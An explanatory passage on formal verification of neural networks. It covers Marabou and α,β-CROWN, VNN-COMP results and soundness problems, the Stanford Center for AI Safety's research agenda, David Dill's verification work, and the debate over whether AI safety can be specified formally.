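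The developers compared Marabou with the verifiers ReluVal and Planet. On four processor cores, Marabou was generally faster than Planet but slower than ReluVal, which relied more heavily on network-level bounds. On 64 cores, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average and solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries within two hours. Reluplex had timed out on four networks for the first property alone.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) described a thorough revision of the verifier. Its 17 authors included five of the original paper's 13 authors, but not Dill. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose founding white paper Dill had co-authored, helped fund the work. After 2019 Dill worked mainly on verifying smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

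Marabou 2.0 uses DeepSoI by default instead of the Reluplex procedure. Reluplex repaired violated constraints from ReLUs and similar functions one by one, whereas DeepSoI adds up all the violations and tries to reduce the total to zero. On 745 queries from four applications, the new version was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

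Researchers have used Marabou to check properties beyond local robustness. One group tested whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating its requirements. Marabou proved that they could not for the vast majority of job profiles tested, but found exceptions. Another group looked for situations in which a robot's navigation network would send it in circles forever. They gave Marabou several linked copies of the network, one for each time step, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found such loops where other search methods found none, and the researchers later saw them in a real robot.

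### Competition results

Since 2020, verifier developers have competed annually in VNN-COMP. The organisers run every program on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. Programs gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Marabou came second in 2023, the best result for a program that did not use graphics processors (GPUs).

Marabou does not appear in the two latest VNN-COMP rankings. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen. Marabou's absence does not show how well it would have done, but the leading verifiers now rely on GPUs, which Marabou 2.0 did not yet support.

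α,β-CROWN won in both years. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network, which quickly gives a rough range for the output. If the range is too wide to settle the query, the program splits the query into cases and computes tighter bounds for many cases at once on a GPU. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tests still include the original ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex needed 50 hours for one of them, but each query now has a limit of 116 seconds.

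Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Bak had earlier shown with Tran that the ACAS Xu networks can lead to collisions.

Some researchers still extend Reluplex itself. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. In this work, Reluplex checks only the final fully connected layers, so a proof covers changes to the features that earlier layers extract, not changes to the image.

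### The size of the networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar trained numbers), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. The VGGNet16 queries concern local robustness. Some allow changes to one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Size alone does not determine how hard a query is, because a change to one pixel may leave most ReLUs on the same linear piece even in a very large network.

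The best verifiers still fail on some harder queries about much smaller networks. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers using a method meant to make them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries, and it failed on 14% of the queries for one of the networks.

Robustness to larger changes also came with lower accuracy. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, classified 84% of its test images correctly and was provably robust on 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%.

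Large language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly combine information from different parts of their input. The competition's image transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while language models have billions or more, at least ten thousand times as many. The image transformers' designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. These networks classify about 60% of their test images correctly.

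One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns chatbots. It covers medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden ReLUs labels the list. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. The proof covers only the small classifier, and it doesn't apply to rewordings that fall outside the box.

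The team behind NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, has begun work on verifying large GPT models.

### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

A wrong UNSAT is a verifier's most dangerous error, because engineers may rely on a proof that does not exist. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the thirteen programs in 2026. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Agate had 955, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. The totals do not separate programming errors from rounding errors.

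A low total of wrong results is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers detect a wrong UNSAT only if another program finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and searches, and its developer describes its UNSAT answers as unsound. It gave 204 UNSAT answers, but the organisers recorded only two wrong results of any kind.

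Two benchmarks therefore contain queries whose answers are known in advance. For one, Edoardo Manino turned 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, adapting the construction Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is NP-complete. The other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which answers are wrong. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove that property while another received credit for "violating" it. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs and recomputed each network's output with the same software. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still received its points, but the organisers did not use the example to penalise another verifier's proof. Some difficulty remains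 because the organisers' software also rounds, while many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic.

Marabou 2.0 can produce the separately checkable proofs that Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017. When linear constraints have no solution, some weighted combination of the equations contradicts the bounds. For example, if x + y = 3 but neither x nor y can exceed 1, then x + y is at most 2. Marabou records such a combination for every case in its search, and the checker only has to redo the sums and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

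Wu and colleagues reported proofs for 113 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Some of the other queries have counterexamples, so they need no proof. The proofs contained more than 1.46 million cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and an established SMT solver confirmed the others. In 2024 the proof option did not yet work with parallel solving, and researchers were still developing a formally verified checker that used precise arithmetic. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for UNSAT answers, but its organisers have made that a long-term goal.

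## The Stanford Center for AI Safety white paper and Dill's case for verification

Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper, were also on the early team of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, or SAFE. The fourth professor on the team was Dorsa Sadigh, who designs autonomous systems that interact safely with people. The Center has existed since at least 2018, when Kochenderfer became a co-director, according to his Stanford University profile.

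The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) credits Dill with co-authoring the "SAFE whitepaper". The white paper is hard to find, but the Center also made its case in an early document for prospective corporate members.

### The Center's argument

The Center's white paper began with the growing use of AI in manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and healthcare, where people expect systems to be both smart and reliable. The Center argued that researchers understand the training algorithms quite well, but that humans find it very hard to reason about the systems that training produces. It called this "unsatisfactory if we are to use AI components in safety-critical systems". The Center was concerned about components failing in cars, aircraft or hospitals, and did not mention alignment or extinction risk in the paper.

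The first of the Center's three research topics was formal techniques, which covered writing specifications for systems with AI components, verifying those systems, analysing their robustness to adversarial examples and generating test cases automatically. The Center thus treated specification as a research problem in its own right and planned to improve testing as well as proof.

The second topic was learning and control, which includes how a machine can explore and plan safely. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an article by Steve Eglash of the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives examples from Stanford research. Sadigh and Kochenderfer were teaching autonomous cars to find out what other drivers intend. To change lanes, the car edges towards the gap and monitors the driver behind. It continues if that driver slows down, and goes back to try again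 later if the driver speeds up. Marco Pavone's group predicted several things a driver might do, and added a separate controller to override the car's plan if the driver did something else that threatened safety. Engineers cannot learn from a proof about a network how people will react to it, so they need research of this kind as well.

The third topic, transparency, covered fairness, explanation, and the diagnosis and repair of faults. Eglash described a method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang that estimates how a prediction would have changed without a particular training example. He also imagined a classifier that recognises a dog at the seaside by the waves behind it. Such a network could pass a local robustness check, because small changes to the image might not change the label. An explanation of the prediction would be more likely to reveal that the network relied on the waves.

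By 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed fifteen professors, including specialists in law and medicine, but kept the same three topics. The 2026 overview has five research areas, including verification and the safety of foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as language models. The Center now lists alignment as a subject, and its affiliate Steve Luby studies catastrophic risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao direct the Center, and Dill is a faculty affiliate.

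The Center repeated its original argument word for word in 2026. Trained systems are hard to reason about, and language models are, if anything, harder, but verifiers derived from Reluplex cannot yet handle models that large. On its home page, *Advancing Safe & Trustworthy AI*, the Center describes formal methods as a way to make "conventional software and hardware systems" safe, though in the overview it still promises proofs about neural networks.

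### Dill's 2017 talk

Dill gave a talk on Reluplex in the first half of 2017. His is the only name on the slides, but they summarise the paper by Katz and colleagues, so they are weak evidence of any view he held independently of his co-authors.

He described a neural network as a "black box" solution and called this "An advantage, but also a drawback". He did not elaborate on the slide, but presumably the advantage is that engineers do not have to work out the rules themselves, and the drawback is that they cannot read the rules afterwards. He gave the goal as "Prove that some properties of NN are guaranteed", and considered such proofs crucial for raising confidence in the ACAS Xu networks. The goal is modest, since he did not say that proving some properties would make a network safe. He also qualified the soundness of Reluplex with the words "Modulo floating point".

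Dill ended with a list of next steps, and Marabou later covered many of them, including support for more kinds of functions, a search that reduces all the violations together, and proof certificates.

The first item on Dill's list was a "more complete verification of ACAS Xu". According to Stanford HAI, the error that Reluplex had found in one network was later absent from a different, corrected network. But Bak and Tran found that the original networks could still lead to collisions. Most of Dill's list concerned making the verifier faster, more reliable or more expressive. He did not discuss how engineers should decide which properties to prove, and the collisions suggest that this decision was at least as important as improving the verifier.

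### Training software, smart contracts and invariants

Dill's other recent papers, all co-authored, mostly concern ordinary software, where people can often write an exact specification. "Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics" (2017), which he wrote with Daniel Selsam and Liang, deals with the software that trains a model, whereas Reluplex analyses the trained model.

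Bugs in training software can be hard to notice because training often works in spite of them. Suppose a program has to find the number w that minimises (w − 3)². The gradient is 2(w − 3), and at each step the program subtracts a tenth of it from w. If a programmer forgets the factor of 2, the first step from w = 0 leads to 0.3 instead of 0.6. But after 100 steps, both versions are within 0.001 of the answer, 3, so a tester who looks only at the result will see nothing wrong. In a large network, a similar mistake might slightly reduce accuracy, and the developers might blame the data.

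If the developers try to prove that the code computes the true gradient, the proof will fail because of the missing factor. Even a successful proof gives little assurance about the trained model, since correct software can learn dangerous behavior from poor examples. A verifier like Reluplex instead examines only the final weights, so its proofs hold even if the training software had bugs.

From 2020 to 2022, Dill published papers on the Move Prover, a verifier for smart contracts written in Move, a programming language from Meta. Payment programs suit verification because much of what they should do is easy to state. A transfer between accounts must leave the total amount of money unchanged. Suppose a program reads both balances, subtracts 10 from the first and adds 10 to the second. If someone with 100 coins makes a transfer to their own account, the program reads 100 twice, writes 90 and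 then overwrites it with 110, so the owner gains 10 coins. A tester may not think of this case, but a verifier that allows the two accounts to be the same will find it.

A programming language can also rule out some errors in advance. If a language lets programs move a coin but not copy it, no program can create money by duplicating coins, and nobody has to prove this for each contract. Dill and six colleagues described this kind of design in their 2020 paper "Resources: A Safe Language Abstraction for Money".

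Even for ordinary code, writing specifications takes work. "ClassInvGen" (2025), by Chuyue Sun, Dill and six others, including Barrett, is about using large language models to write class invariants. A class is a template for objects in a program, and a class invariant is a condition that every such object must satisfy before and after each operation. If an object holds a list and a separate count of its items, one invariant is that the count equals the list's length. A delete operation that removes an item without lowering the count would violate it.

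This could greatly reduce the labour that Dill had long seen as an obstacle to formal methods. But a model that infers invariants from faulty code may describe the fault as if it were intended. For the faulty list, it might propose that the count is always at least the number of items. A verifier could prove this because the code satisfies it, but the bug would remain.

Dill had also co-authored a 2019 paper on training a neural network to solve logical formulas. If such a network proposes values to satisfy a formula, a program can check them by substitution, so the network doesn't have to be trustworthy. A verifier can likewise establish that code satisfies an invariant, but only someone who knows what the code is for can say whether it is the right invariant.

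### The specification objection

People may be unable to write down what they want from AI systems that act in the open world. John Launchbury, who worked at DARPA, the US defence research agency, raised this problem in 2017, the year Reluplex appeared. In his *Keynote Presentation*, he asked how anyone could verify face recognition when it is unclear even how to state a correctness property.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sets out five challenges for verifying AI. Sadigh joined Dill on the Center's early team, so the Center's members knew the difficulty well. In the approach the paper describes, a verifier needs mathematical descriptions of the system, its environment and the property the system should have. Each is hard to produce for a car that partly drives itself, because the system includes trained networks, the environment includes other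 drivers and pedestrians, and "drive safely" is not yet a mathematical property.

The ACAS Xu proofs avoided much of this difficulty. Katz and colleagues had an exact description of the networks and chose properties that aviation engineers could write as inequalities. They mostly left out the environment, because each property concerned a single advisory.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that anyone could describe the environment well enough for strong guarantees. He argued that formal verification works by deduction from fully specified rules, and that we have nothing close to a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get sufficiently accurate models and data about the starting conditions. Verifying a delivery robot, for example, might require data on how slippery every pavement is.

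*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building these descriptions explicitly. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Barrett co-authored the paper, but Dill did not. Sanjit Seshia, the first author of the 2016 paper on the challenges, was also a co-author, so he evidently did not see them as a reason to give up.

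The proposal makes the assumptions easier to examine, but how far a proof applies to the real world still depends on the accuracy of the world model. The ACAS Xu collisions show that a simplified model is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. A collision under the favourable conditions that Bak and Tran assumed is a serious fault. If they had found none, real aircraft might still have collided because of a faulty sensor or a delayed turn.

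Steve Omohundro, another signer, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Critics of verification often cite the halting problem, which is that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Similar results rule out a verifier that works for all software, but engineers don't need one if they can choose designs whose safety is easy to prove. For example, the designers of a programming language for handling money can forbid programs from copying it. A ReLU network always stops after a fixed number of layers, so complete verifiers for such networks exist, though they are sometimes too slow.

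Omohundro agreed that it was worth understanding why so few engineers had adopted formal methods. In his comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argued that this could soon change, because people would face much more powerful adversaries and AI would get better at mathematics. He also conceded that the transition to provably safe systems "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

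His advice to design for verification is strongest where engineers control the whole design, as they can with a payment system. Self-driving cars also have to deal with pedestrians, whose behaviour engineers don't control. For these cars, Omohundro wanted manufacturers to analyse safety at several levels and publish certificates that a computer can check. One of the harms he listed was an attacker taking control of many cars and using them to block the roads. This could happen without breaking a rule against collisions, since each car might be standing still. The example supports his call for analysis at several levels, but it also supports Dickson, because someone has to think of a harm before anyone can prove that it will not happen.

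Omohundro also predicted that AI systems able to prove theorems and produce verified software would soon be powerful and widely available. Such systems could do much of the work of verifying software, but a proof about a program that an AI system writes establishes nothing about the system's own behavior.
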